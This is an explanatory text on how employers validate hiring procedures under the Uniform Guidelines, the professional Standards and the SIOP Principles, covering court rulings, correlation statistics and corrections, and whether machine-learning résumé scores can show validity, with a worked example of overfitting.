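The agencies did not generally prefer one validation method over the others. In its 1979 answers, the EEOC told employers to choose one that suited the procedure and the job and was practical to carry out. Employers could also mix methods, for example by supporting a physical test with a content study and an interview with a criterion-related study. Under every method, people who do better on the procedure should, on average, do better on the job. A criterion-related study checks this most directly.

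### Criterion-related studies

Before starting a study, the employer has to decide whether it is technically feasible. The study needs enough people for a statistically significant result, a wide enough range of scores and of job performance, and an unbiased, reliable and relevant measure of performance.

A narrow range of scores can weaken the correlation a study finds, which is easy to overlook. If a company has hired only the top-scoring quarter of its applicants, everyone it can study has a fairly high score. A correlation that would be 0.30 among all applicants then shrinks to about 0.15 among the people hired, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves. The agencies do not expect an employer to hire people just to make a study possible. An employer with too few workers in a job can combine jobs that involve essentially the same work, join other employers in a cooperative study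 or, under certain conditions, borrow a study from elsewhere.

The employer then reviews the job to decide what the score should predict. This does not always require a full job analysis, which is a detailed statement of what people do in the job and other relevant facts about it. For production rates, errors, lateness, absence and length of service, the employer only has to show that the measure matters in its own workplace. A fairly short review could therefore be enough for a call centre that wanted to predict how long agents stay. To use supervisors' overall ratings, the call centre would have to study the job and show that such ratings are an appropriate measure, which the paper mill in *Albemarle* had not done.

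Ratings can also be biased. If supervisors rate Black agents a few points too low, a score with the same bias will correlate better with the ratings than an unbiased score would, and so will look like the better predictor. Under section 14B, employers should consider possible bias both when they choose a criterion and when they apply it, and should prepare the rating method and the instructions to raters carefully. They should be especially careful if measured performance differs significantly between groups. They also have to keep the scores from influencing the ratings. A supervisor who knows that a new agent scored 95 may well rate the agent higher because of it, and the correlation will then partly reflect that knowledge.

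Employers can collect the data in two ways. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants and measures their performance after they have worked for a while. In a concurrent study, it compares the scores and performance of current employees. A concurrent study is faster, but current employees have already passed one round of selection and have learned things on the job that applicants have not. The EEOC told employers to take such differences into account. In both designs, participants should, as far as feasible, resemble the candidates normally available in the labour market, including in race, sex and ethnicity. Where feasible, an employer whose procedure has adverse impact should generally also check whether the scores predict fairly for each group.

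### How large a correlation is large enough?

Such a study usually produces a validity coefficient, the correlation *r* between the scores and the criterion, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight line fitted to the scores doesn't help predict performance, and at 1 it predicts performance perfectly.

The agencies generally consider a procedure related to the criterion if the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, the same 5% convention as for gaps in pass rates. With *n* people in the study, the usual test calculates

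t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and the correlation is significant if *t* is above roughly 2 or below roughly −2. Turning the formula around gives the smallest correlation that passes:

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | How often the higher scorer of two people is the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 59% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 51% |

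The last column again assumes bell curves, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A significant result with 50 people means the score was at least moderately informative in the study, but with 1,000 people even an almost useless score can be significant. The call-centre vendor has records of 2,000 past agents, so a correlation of 0.044 would be statistically significant.

Small studies, by contrast, can miss a real correlation. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 50 people will find a significant result only about 28% of the time. This supports the agencies' advice that a non-significant result should not necessarily discourage an employer from investigating further.

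Under Section 14B(6), relying on a procedure with a significant but low correlation from a large number of people "will be subject to close review" if the procedure has a large adverse impact. Relying on a single procedure that relates to only one of many job duties is also subject to close review. But the agencies set no minimum correlation, preferring to judge each case by the size of the correlation, the importance of what the criterion covers, the degree of adverse impact and the availability of other procedures that are at least about as valid. An employer with a correlation of 0.10 therefore can't tell from the Guidelines whether that is enough to prove validity.

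Chance can also inflate a correlation. If an employer tries 20 measures that are unrelated to performance and to each other, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will correlate with performance at the 0.05 significance level. Fitting a formula to the data makes this worse. If a computer finds the weights for 20 useless inputs that best match the ratings of 100 employees, the resulting score will typically have a correlation of around 0.45 with those ratings and around zero with the ratings of the next 100 employees.

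Under Section 14B(7), employers should not rely on a few measures picked out of many, or on "optimal statistical weights" computed in one sample, without a safeguard. The two safeguards it lists are a large sample and cross-validation, which means checking the formula on people whose data were not used to fit it. The rule was written for the regression formulas of the 1970s, but it applies almost word for word to machine learning.

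### Content validity

In a content study, the employer argues that the procedure is valid because it resembles the job. This requires a thorough job analysis but no performance data. The analysis should identify the important work behaviours, how important each one is, and any products that result from them, and it should concentrate on what an observer can see or hear.

The employer then shows that the procedure is a representative sample of those behaviours or products. The employer can also test knowledge, a skill or an ability, but only if it defines the thing tested in terms of observable work and shows that an important part of the job requires it. For a knowledge test, the EEOC wanted each item linked to a particular work behaviour and matched to the job's level of difficulty.

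A test has a stronger claim to content validity when it closely resembles the work itself. A written test may suit editing or bookkeeping, which people do on paper. The agencies doubted that written tests could come close enough to selling, supervising, repairing cars or fighting fires.

Prior experience can also qualify if the specific things a person did before resemble the specific things the new job requires. A call centre could argue this for experience of answering customers' calls, but it would have more trouble justifying a requirement for a college degree in any subject.

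A content study cannot be the sole or main support for a procedure that depends on inferences about mental processes. The EEOC text lists intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership and spatial ability as traits that an employer cannot validate in this way. An employer cannot directly observe a trait like dependability, and so cannot sample it. But punctuality and attendance in a previous job are observable behaviours, so an employer can use a content study to support a procedure that measures them. The procedure's label makes no difference. A content study could support a "dependability score" that only counts missed shifts, but not a "work sample" that rates people's character from how they talk.

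Second, content validity does not cover what employees will learn on the job. A call centre that trains every new agent to use its software can't justify a test of that software by pointing out that agents use it all day. Content validity can still cover abilities that take a long time to acquire. If agents must speak Spanish and the company does not teach it, a Spanish test is fine.

### Construct validity

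An employer that wants to select for a trait such as conscientiousness has to use construct validation or run a criterion-related study. Construct validation takes a series of studies, and the agencies described it as "an extensive and arduous effort".

A construct validity study starts with a job analysis that identifies the important work behaviours and the traits, or constructs, that the employer believes people need to perform them well. The employer must name each construct and define it clearly enough to distinguish it from others. The employer then needs evidence that the procedure measures the construct and that the construct is related to performing the important behaviours.

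For the second link, the agencies want at least one criterion-related study that meets the standards of section 14B, so an employer using construct validation still has to collect performance data. If a vendor shows that its score agrees closely with an established personality questionnaire, that supports only the first link, and someone still has to show that people with higher scores do the work better.

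The agencies would accept a construct claim without a new criterion-related study only if someone had already done one elsewhere and the employer met the conditions for borrowing it. They took this approach, which they called cautious, because in 1978 psychologists had published little on construct validation in employment. Construct validation is attractive mainly because one body of research can support the same procedure for several jobs that share only some important behaviours. The agencies would still want criterion evidence covering the shared behaviours before an employer extended the procedure to jobs outside the original research.

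### From a valid score to a justified use

Even a good study supports only the use it examined. If it shows that people below a certain pass mark usually fail at the job, it does not justify a much higher pass mark or a ranking of everyone who passed. If it tested a particular set of weights, the employer has to use those weights.

Ranking requires extra evidence because the employer is claiming that a higher score means better performance throughout the range it uses. The EEOC gave the example of a warehouse job in which workers must lift 50 pounds. The employer can require applicants to lift that much, but it can't rank them by how much more they can lift unless it shows that stronger workers do the job better. Ranking is easier to justify for a typing pool, where typing is nearly the whole job and faster, more accurate typists produce more.

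A criterion-related study can justify ranking applicants by score with mathematical evidence that higher scorers tend to perform better. A content study can justify it only with a job analysis or other data showing that the procedure measures something that distinguishes better workers from adequate ones.

Section 5 contains several other limits on use:

- Employers should generally not select people on things they could learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has adverse impact.
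- They can test for a higher-level job only if most of the people who stay will probably reach it within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years.
- They should give and score the procedure under standardized conditions.

An employer may use a procedure before finishing its validation research only if it already has substantial evidence of validity and a study in progress that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. Under the 1979 answers, evidence is "substantial" if it supports a strong inference that full proof will soon follow, for example when the overall correlation is in and only the fairness analysis is missing. The employer may still owe back pay and legal fees if the procedure turns out to violate the Guidelines.

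The agencies set no expiry date for validity evidence, but an employer should consider whether the job or the labour market has changed since the study. For example, if a call centre now sends simple questions to a chatbot and leaves angry customers to its agents, a study from three years ago may no longer describe the agents' work.

### The records an employer has to keep

Under Section 9, the agencies will not accept a procedure's reputation, name, sales literature, testimonials, number of users or sellers' credentials in place of evidence that it is valid. Software buyers are likely to have many of these on file. In 1979 the EEOC added that an unsupported assurance from a federal official is not acceptable either. The agencies encourage employers to have professionals supervise their selection, and give some weight to a thorough job analysis and careful development, but neither replaces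 documented evidence.

What they do want is in section 15, which marks many items as "essential". A report that lacks one of these is incomplete unless the employer can show that the information was unavailable for reasons beyond its control, or irrelevant. For a criterion-related study, the essential items include:

- when and where the employer analysed the job and collected the data, and how much time passed between the scores and the performance measures;
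- how it chose the criterion, what instructions it gave to raters and what it did to prevent bias;
- the size of the sample and its make-up by race, sex and ethnic group;
- a complete description of the procedure, including any weights given to its parts;
- averages, spreads and correlations for each relevant group large enough to analyse, and correlations for everyone together, including the figures before any statistical correction;
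- the alternatives that the employer investigated;
- the reasons for the chosen cutoff or ranking, with evidence that supports that use.

The employer should also keep each person's scores and performance measures and every rater's ratings, with names removed, in case an agency asks for them. With all of these records, an outside psychologist could redo most of the analysis.

A report on a content study has to show which work behaviour each part of the procedure samples. A report on a construct study has to include a definition of the trait, evidence that the procedure measures it, and the criterion-related studies. Employers with 100 or fewer workers can keep simpler records, but they should keep any validity evidence they have for a procedure they believe has adverse impact.

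Employers cannot get a procedure approved in advance. The agencies review validity evidence only during an investigation or compliance review, and they warned in 1979 that studies begun just before a lawsuit had seldom proved adequate.

### How strictly courts have applied the text

Judge Newman (1980), in *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Service Com'n*, described a far more careful effort than the paper mill's. On June 30, 1979, New York City gave a written exam to 36,797 people who wanted to join the police. To prepare it, the city's personnel department interviewed 49 officers and 49 supervisors, drew up a list of 71 tasks and cut it to 42. It sent a questionnaire about the tasks to 5,600 officers, and 2,600 replied. Panels of officers then named five abilities that the tasks required, such as recalling facts and filling out forms. The department divided the exam's 100 questions among these abilities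 according to their importance.

The weak point was how the questions were written. Eleven police officers wrote them, many without having seen the task list or the descriptions of the five abilities. Department staff and another panel reviewed the questions.

Read literally, the Uniform Guidelines do not allow an employer to use content validity to support a test of judgment or personality. This was a problem for the city because 30 of the 100 questions covered "human relations skills" and could easily be seen as measuring those traits. The federal appeals court in New York declined to read the Guidelines so rigidly. According to *Validation requirements for civil service test* (2011), a short summary of the ruling, the court took a "functional" approach. A content study could be acceptable if the employer had a suitable job analysis, reasonably competent test-makers, a test whose content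 was related to the job, and a scoring system that picked out people better able to do it.

Syfert's *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Serv. Comm'n* indexes later decisions that cite the case and shows what other courts took from it. The New York court still required tests of general qualities to meet the rigorous standards of construct validation. It also held that judges should always consider the Guidelines but not treat them as conclusive. It wanted some independent basis for cutoffs, which could be a professional estimate of the ability the job requires instead of a criterion-related study.

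The court still affirmed that the city's use of the exam violated Title VII, though it threw out the trial judge's remedy, which included a 50% minority hiring quota. The city had called up candidates in order of score, and the court would allow this only if the test was so valid that even "one- or two-point differences in scores" could reasonably be expected to reflect differences in performance. That is a demanding condition for a 100-question exam. With nearly 37,000 candidates and only 101 possible scores, an average of more than 360 people shared each score, so one more correct answer could move someone past hundreds of others.

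Employers have since used the functional approach to defend their tests. IPMA-HR, an association for public-sector personnel staff, reports that Buffalo argued its case on the *Guardians* factors, and that the trial judge noted the warning against applying the Guidelines too rigidly. In 2010 the judge also accepted that if the city's first exam was valid, a later exam designed to resemble it was valid too.

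In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), the First Circuit reviewed written exams for promotion to police sergeant in Boston and other Massachusetts communities. The trial judge had found that Boston's exam had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic candidates but was a valid way to choose sergeants, and the First Circuit affirmed. Syfert lists *Lopez* among the decisions that cite the pages of *Guardians* on ranking and cutoffs. A written exam can sample what a sergeant needs to know, but in 1979 the agencies doubted that it could resemble the work of supervising people closely enough. An employer that read only the Guidelines might have expected Boston to need more evidence than it did.

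In Philadelphia, the first appeal over a running test had the opposite outcome, and the court required more than the text of the Guidelines does. Judge Mansmann (1999), in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, reviewed a rule that applicants for the transit police had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In the two years at issue, 55.6% of men and 6.7% of women passed. A consultant had asked 20 experienced officers what they could reasonably be expected to run. They suggested a mile in full gear in just under 12 minutes, which he rejected as too easy. He first considered requiring an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, then recommended a cutoff that corresponds to 42.5.

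The transit authority's experts found that fitter officers made more arrests and won more commendations. The trial judge thought this was enough, but the appeals court held that a cutoff with a discriminatory effect must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary" to do the job successfully. Evidence that "more is better" shows that fitness is related to the work, but it doesn't show where to set the cutoff. One of the authority's own experts had testified that this relationship could justify any cutoff. Many serving officers had failed the fitness test without being disciplined for poor performance, and a woman hired by mistake after failing the run had gone on to win commendations.

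The dissenting judge correctly pointed out that the Guidelines are less strict, since they let employers set a cutoff by "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency". But the majority was interpreting the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which was passed after the Guidelines were issued. The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* complained that the ruling would stop employers from testing for the best candidates, and contrasted it with an Eighth Circuit decision from the same year that gave employers more latitude. The complaint goes too far, because the ruling concerned cutoffs and the Guidelines allow ranking where the evidence supports it.

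The case went back for more evidence, and the court upheld the same cutoff. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, Judge Barry (2002) relied on a study of 12 job standards. People who passed the run met the standards 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. The court read "minimum qualifications" to mean that a person is likely to be able to do the job, and rejected the plaintiffs' argument that a cutoff is too high if some people below it could do the job.

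Success rates are much better evidence for a cutoff than a correlation is. But if fitter people do better, those above almost any cutoff will succeed more often than those below it. The people who matter most are those who just missed the cutoff, and the average for everyone who failed may make them look worse than they are.

The court also accepted the statistics easily. In 1999 it had worried that one study's correlation might be low enough to call for the "close review" in section 14B(6). In 2002 it said the correlation was "sufficiently high to be statistically significant". But section 14B(6) is about correlations that are low even though they are significant. If significance were enough, the call-centre vendor could defend a correlation of 0.05.

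## How do the Standards and the Principles differ from the Guidelines?

A psychologist working from the Standards would not be satisfied by a correlation of 0.05, however statistically significant, and might not be satisfied by one of 0.50, because an employer also has to consider what the criterion means, whether the procedure suits the full range of applicants and whether the evidence holds up across groups. The Guidelines contain some version of each requirement. The larger difference is that the Standards rest on a different idea of validity, which gives an employer more freedom to choose its evidence but fewer fixed rules to rely on.

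### A single concept of validity

The Guidelines set out three kinds of validity study, and the 1974 edition of the Standards described the same three. The 2014 edition instead treats validity as a single concept, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On this view, it is a mistake to call a test valid without saying what for. A score that helps the call centre screen applicants may be useless for choosing team leaders.

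To validate a score, the employer lists the claims that its use depends on and looks for evidence on each. The call centre's list might include these:

- Supervisors' ratings reflect how well agents handle calls.
- The score predicts the ratings of agents whose records the vendor did not use to fit the model.
- The facts in a résumé mean the same for today's applicants as they did for the 2,000 past agents.
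- Applicants who score just above 60 tend to do better than those just below.

Strong evidence for one claim does nothing for the others. Predicting the ratings well, for instance, does not show that the ratings are sound.

The employer should also look for other explanations of the scores. A score may miss part of what the employer wants to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. For example, the call-centre model has no input for patience with angry callers. A score may also reflect something irrelevant, which psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. This would happen if applicants who paid someone to write their résumés scored higher because of the wording.

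### The five sources of evidence

Some evidence comes from the content of the procedure. Experienced agents could compare the model's inputs with a list of the job's tasks. They would probably judge years of customer service relevant, but not the word "dynamic" in a résumé, even if it correlated with ratings among past agents. Reviewers could also check whether any interview questions use harder English than the job requires.

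Response processes are the steps by which people produce their answers and judges rate them. In an essay exam, the examiner would check that raters were responding to the argument and not to the handwriting. The 2014 text refers to human judges, but the same check works for a model. The call centre could submit one résumé in two layouts, or one recorded answer with and without background noise, and see whether the score changes. It could also ask its supervisors what they considered when they rated past agents, which nobody could establish in *Albemarle*.

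Evidence about internal structure matters when a vendor makes claims about the parts of a score. If a vendor reports "empathy" and "dependability" separately, but the two correlate at 0.95 across applicants, it is selling nearly the same number under two names. A single weighted sum involves no such claim, and its inputs, such as experience and short-lived jobs, don't have to correlate with each other for the sum to predict ratings.

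The fourth source is the relation between scores and other variables, which includes criterion-related studies and comparisons with other measures. For example, an empathy score from video interviews should agree fairly closely with other measures of empathy and less closely with measures of vocabulary. An employer defending a cutoff should also report how well people at particular score levels later perform.

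Under the Standards, the consequences of using a score count as evidence about its validity only in some circumstances. The call centre's impact ratio of 0.70 does not make its score invalid, but it gives the company a reason to look for the cause. The interpretation of the score remains valid if the gap reflects a real difference in skills that agents need, but not if the gap comes from something unrelated to the work, even when scores still correlate with ratings. For example, the penalty for short-lived jobs might most affect people who held seasonal jobs. The interpretation may also be invalid if the vendor left out a relevant skill that it could easily have measured and on which the groups differ less.

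Some theorists object that this definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should use it. The Standards do keep the two questions partly separate. An employer might drop a valid personality test because applicants find it intrusive, but that would not make the test less valid.

An employer doesn't need all five sources every time, and no source is inherently better than another. If the employer claims only that its score predicts ratings, it need not show that the score samples the job. Content evidence can also help support a measure of judgment or personality, although under the Guidelines a content study cannot be the main support for one. The drawback of this flexibility is that psychologists must use professional judgment to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Two competent psychologists can disagree, and the Standards set no minimum correlation that would settle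 the matter.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent people's scores would be if the employer repeated the procedure. Deciding what counts as a repetition is difficult. If it means rescoring the same résumé, a weighted sum looks perfectly reliable, because it gives the same score every time. But the applicant might have described the same career in slightly different words on another day and scored differently. A language model may not give even an identical résumé the same rating twice.

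Psychologists express the inconsistency in points on the score scale as the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If the call centre's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, their standard error of measurement is 4. If the errors are normally distributed, an applicant whose scores would average 56 over many repetitions would still reach the cutoff of 60 about one time in six. An applicant who would average 64 would fall below it equally often. Under the Standards, consistency matters more when a decision is hard to reverse, which applies to hiring because rejected applicants are seldom reconsidered.

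The Standards devote a chapter to reliability, while the outline of the Guidelines in the *Code of Federal Regulations* gives it a separate heading only under content studies. Reliability matters because random variation limits how well a score can predict anything. Consistency alone does not make a score valid, since a model that always deducts ten points for a regional accent is also consistent.

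### Fairness and workplace testing

The fairness chapter of the 2014 Standards merged three chapters of the 1999 edition and was the most extensive change in 2014, according to Buros' *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a chapter summary. The fairness chapter's main theme is that fairness is a basic part of validity. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, lists the chapter's four views of fairness: equitable treatment of test takers, access to what the test measures, lack of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of scores.

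The call centre would treat applicants inequitably if it gave only some of them a practice question before the video interview. It would deny access if a deaf person applying to answer customers by text chat had to apply by speaking to a camera. The interview score would have measurement bias if equally capable people from different groups tended to score differently. Validity of interpretation means that a score of 60 supports the same conclusion about any applicant who gets it.

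Neither the list nor the Guidelines' definition of unfairness includes equal pass rates. The Guidelines' definition is narrower and applies when one group typically scores lower but does not perform correspondingly worse on the job. The Standards also cover age, disability and language background, so a company that followed them would have to look at the speech-impairment and graduation-date problems it could ignore under the Guidelines.

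The chapter on workplace testing changed much less. Sackett's *Applying the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing in Employment Settings* describes it as close to the 1999 version, and NCME's *Testing Standards* mentions a reorganisation to clarify which standards apply to employment and which to professional credentials. The chapter treats most employment testing as prediction, and distinguishes the criterion an employer measures from the performance it cares about. It also advises employers to consult existing research before deciding whether to run their own study.

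### What the Principles add

A committee spent three years revising SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) to make them consistent with the 2014 Standards. It invited comments from members of the profession and obtained a legal review, and the American Psychological Association's council approved the revision in August 2018. SIOP (2024) refers employers considering AI-based assessments to the *Principles*.

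The Principles share the Standards' concept of validity and give more detailed advice on using it in hiring. Employers often have too few people in a job to run a good study, and much of the advice is about this problem. The Principles describe three ways to use evidence from elsewhere.

An employer can transport a study by relying on another organisation's research on the same procedure. The call centre might use an insurer's study if agents at both companies do much the same work and the applicants are comparable. Section 7 of the Guidelines also allows this if the original study meets the agencies' standards and job analyses show that people in the two jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study should also examine fairness for the groups that matter in the borrowing employer's labour market, although the employer may rely provisionally on a study that doesn't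 if it cannot feasibly do a fairness study itself.

Synthetic validity works from the parts of a job. Suppose research across many jobs shows that a listening test correlates 0.30 with how well people deal with customers and 0.10 with how accurately they enter data. If these two parts make up the call-centre job, count equally and correlate 0.20 with each other, the expected correlation with the whole job is:

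(0.30 + 0.10) / √(2 + 2 × 0.20) ≈ 0.26

Validating a test requires knowing how it relates to each part of the job and how much each part matters, but it doesn't require studying the whole job.

Meta-analysis combines many studies of similar procedures, and psychologists call its use in validating tests validity generalization. They once thought that a test's validity varied widely between workplaces, because the correlations did. Much of that variation can come from chance. If ten employers each study 100 people and the true correlation is 0.20 at all ten, results as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.39 would not be unusual. The employer with 0.01 might wrongly conclude that the test doesn't work there. A meta-analysis averages the results and estimates how much variation remains after allowing for chance. If little remains, the average may be a better guide than a small local study.

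Under the Standards, this argument is strong when the studies are numerous, resemble the new situation and give consistent results after correction. Local evidence is more valuable when the new situation differs markedly from those already studied. Decades of studies of ability tests are therefore of little help to the call centre in judging a score that a vendor built last year from résumé wording.

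### Correcting a correlation

Meta-analysts usually correct correlations for two things that make them too small. One is an unreliable criterion. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and a widely used estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings is 0.52. No score can closely match a rating that depends so much on who gives it. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be with a perfectly reliable criterion:

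corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(criterion reliability)

An observed 0.20 becomes 0.20 / √0.52, or about 0.28. When psychologists estimate how useful a score is in practice, they do not make the same correction for the score itself, because the employer has to use the score with its inconsistencies.

The other correction is for restricted range, the narrowing that occurs when an employer can study only the people it hired. If *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores, the usual formula is:

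corrected correlation = *ru* / √[1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)]

If a company hires strictly the top quarter of applicants by score, *u* is about 2.03. The formula then corrects a correlation of 0.15 among employees to about 0.30 among applicants. Also correcting for a criterion reliability of 0.52 raises the estimate to about 0.40.

These corrections can mislead if their assumptions are wrong. The vendor's 2,000 agents joined the company before the score existed, so hiring may hardly have narrowed the range of their scores. If *u* were only 1.1, the two corrections together would raise 0.15 to 0.23. The company could check by scoring the past agents with the software and comparing their range with that of the applicants, who have all been scored already.

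Correction for attenuation also does not remove bias that supervisors share. If every supervisor underrates the same group, their ratings may still agree very well. Nor does correction make a weak result statistically significant. In a study of 50 people, a raw correlation of 0.28 would be right at the threshold for significance, but a raw correlation of 0.20 corrected to 0.28 is still not significant, because the correction raises the margin of error in proportion. Under the Standards, researchers should report both the original and the corrected figures and explain how they made the correction.

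### The three documents compared

| | Guidelines | Standards | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers validation | Adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group | Any proposed use of a test score | Any use of a selection procedure |
| Kinds of evidence | Criterion-related, content or construct study, each with its own rules | One argument for validity, drawing on five sources | The same concept, with advice specific to hiring |
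| Local study or generalization | A local study, a cooperative one, or a borrowed one if the jobs involve the same major behaviours | Depends on how large, consistent and relevant past research is | Accepts transported studies, synthetic validity and meta-analysis |
| Meaning of fairness | Score differences between groups should match differences in job performance | Equitable treatment, access, unbiased measurement and valid interpretation | A social judgment with several meanings, which psychologists separate from statistical bias |
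| Documentation | Impact records, plus a list of essential items for each type of study | Enough about uses, samples and conditions for users to judge whether the evidence applies to them | Enough for another qualified professional to evaluate and repeat the study |
| Force | Agency guidance that courts consider but need not follow, now being withdrawn | Professional standard, not legally binding | Professional guidance, not legally binding |

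### Are the Guidelines out of date?

In a 2011 article, "The Uniform Guidelines are a detriment to the field of personnel selection", the psychologists McDaniel, Kepes and Banks argued that the agencies had based federal policy on ideas that researchers had since abandoned, including the belief that a test's validity depends heavily on the particular workplace. As a result, they said, employers were spending money on local studies that were often too small to be informative.

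Tonowski (2015), in *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection*, replied to critics who charged that the Guidelines have "substantial influence" on selection but are "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice". He thought that most of their concerns were not primarily a problem with the Guidelines, and that revising the text would not necessarily address them and would create new complications. In his view, both the problem and its solution lay with the psychological profession.

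The critics have the better argument on validity generalization, at least for tests with a long research record, because Section 7's requirement for matching job analyses can exclude evidence that is statistically stronger than anything one employer could produce. Their argument is much weaker for new procedures, because an employer following the Standards has no large body of research to rely on either when nobody has studied a score before. Some of the oldest parts of the Guidelines, such as the requirement to check a formula on new data, agree almost completely with current professional advice.

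### What courts have made of professional standards

Under section 5C of the Guidelines, the validation rules should match professional standards. The section cites the 1974 Standards, as well as textbooks and journals on personnel selection, as sources of those standards. An employer can therefore argue that the Guidelines should change as professional standards change.

Courts were consulting those standards before 1978. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court cited the 1966 edition when it criticised the mill for validating its tests on experienced workers and then giving them to inexperienced applicants. A year later, it cited the same edition in *Washington v. Davis*, a case about a verbal test for police recruits, for the point that psychologists accept more than one method of validation. In *Guardians*, Judge Newman wrote that employment testing "is not primarily a legal subject", which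 helps explain why his court was willing to depart from the letter of the Guidelines.

The Principles have had a similar reception. In a manual written when the 1987 edition was the latest, the California State Personnel Board reported that courts had used them as a source of technical information and deferred to them.

Judges do not always accept what leading researchers recommend, though. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box* (1989), an employer defended a general ability test for office jobs with testimony from John Hunter, one of the psychologists who developed validity generalization. The Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected this defence because Hunter had not visited the office or studied the jobs there, and it wanted evidence that they resembled the jobs in the research. A company that relies on meta-analysis would be wise to have a job analysis as well, even if its psychologist considers a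 short one sufficient.

### The revision of the Standards

The three associations are now revising the 2014 Standards. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee on June 12, 2024. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April 10 joint session on the Foundations chapters, which cover validity, reliability and fairness. In the notice for a second session, on test development, scoring and documentation, AERA and NCME described the revision as work in progress and invited input. The latest edition on the official website, AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, is the 2014 one, which is free.

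The revision has therefore not yet produced a new rule on automated scoring. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents asked for standards on AI, machine learning and automation, but the committee does not have to add them.

Standard 4.19 of the 2014 edition already covers scoring by algorithm. Under it, developers who use an algorithm to score complex responses should document the characteristics of responses at each score level and the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. The accompanying comment recommends research before the algorithm is used, such as checking how often it agrees with human scorers. It also recommends evidence that the algorithm does not introduce bias against subgroups.

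NCME acknowledges a tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them. The comment on Standard 4.19 offers a compromise in which a developer keeps the details secret but describes the algorithm in general terms and lets independent experts examine it under a confidentiality agreement.

The rule fits essay scoring better than hiring. A trained human's mark is usually the best available measure of the writing in an essay, but an interviewer's rating is only a prediction of how someone will do the job.

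## Can a machine-learning score meet these requirements?

An employer that distrusts interviewers' ratings can instead fit a model directly to records of past employees' performance. If the model then predicts the performance of people whose records were not used to fit it, its vendor can argue that the score correlates with a measure of job performance in new data, which is what a criterion-related study is supposed to show. On this view, nobody needs to know why the inputs predict performance.

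### Is prediction enough?

Selection psychologists had this argument long before machine learning, about biodata questionnaires, which ask applicants about their lives. In empirical keying, an employer compares the answers of its best and worst workers and gives points for answers that are more common among the best. If 60% of the best call-centre agents and 35% of the worst once worked in a shop, shop work earns points. Owning a dog would earn the same points if it separated the two groups equally well. A résumé ranker does much the same thing with far more items.

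*Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) describes the two camps. Some psychologists have long objected to biodata and similar predictors because no theory connects them to the job. Others reply that if scores predict something the organisation cares about, the reason is merely "nice to know". The paper's example of a model that finds theology coursework predicts sales success is awkward for the second camp.

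The Guidelines favour the second camp more than one might expect. Section 14B requires an employer to review the job to choose the criterion, but it doesn't require a theory of why each input predicts that criterion. An empirically keyed questionnaire can therefore pass, and in principle a machine-learning model can too.

The first camp's legal reply is that a plaintiff's lawyer will certainly ask in court what theology has to do with selling. The Standards and the Principles also define validity in terms of both evidence and theory. The camp's practical reply is that an unexplained pattern may have a local cause. Perhaps one talented sales manager happened to recruit from a seminary and trained its graduates well. The correlation would hold in any random sample of that company's staff, then disappear when the manager left.

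An unexplained pattern can also hide unequal treatment. In another example from Tippins and colleagues, past leadership experience predicts how well managers perform, and men get higher ratings, but men have also had more chances to lead. A model that rewards leadership experience would predict the ratings and pass the old inequality on to new applicants.

The second camp is right that a prediction can be accurate without an explanation. But an employer without an explanation can't easily tell when the prediction will fail or what else the score is measuring, and it will have to answer for both if the score has adverse impact.

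### How 30 useless inputs can look impressive

The vendor's argument depends heavily on the words "in new data". Suppose an analyst fits a weighted sum of 30 inputs to the ratings of 100 employees, and none of the inputs has anything to do with performance. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the fitted scores reproduce. With *k* useless inputs and *n* people, ordinary least-squares fitting gives, on average:

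expected R² = k / (n − 1)

Here that is 30/99, or about 0.30, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. On the next 100 applicants, the expected correlation is zero. This is overfitting, in which the analyst has found the 30 weights that best match chance patterns in one group of people, and those patterns differ in other groups.

| Useless inputs | People used in the fitting | Expected R² | Corresponding correlation |
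|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,999 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Section 14B(7) of the Guidelines lists a large sample as a safeguard, but the table shows that how large a sample must be depends on the number of inputs. The call-centre vendor's 2,000 past agents are plenty for 30 inputs but far too few for 1,000.

Overfitting also worsens the predictions of a model that has found a real relationship. Suppose the best possible weights for 30 inputs would give a correlation of 0.30. An analyst who estimates the weights from 100 people will typically see a correlation of about 0.60 in those people and about 0.13 in new ones. With 2,000 people, the figures are about 0.32 and 0.28.

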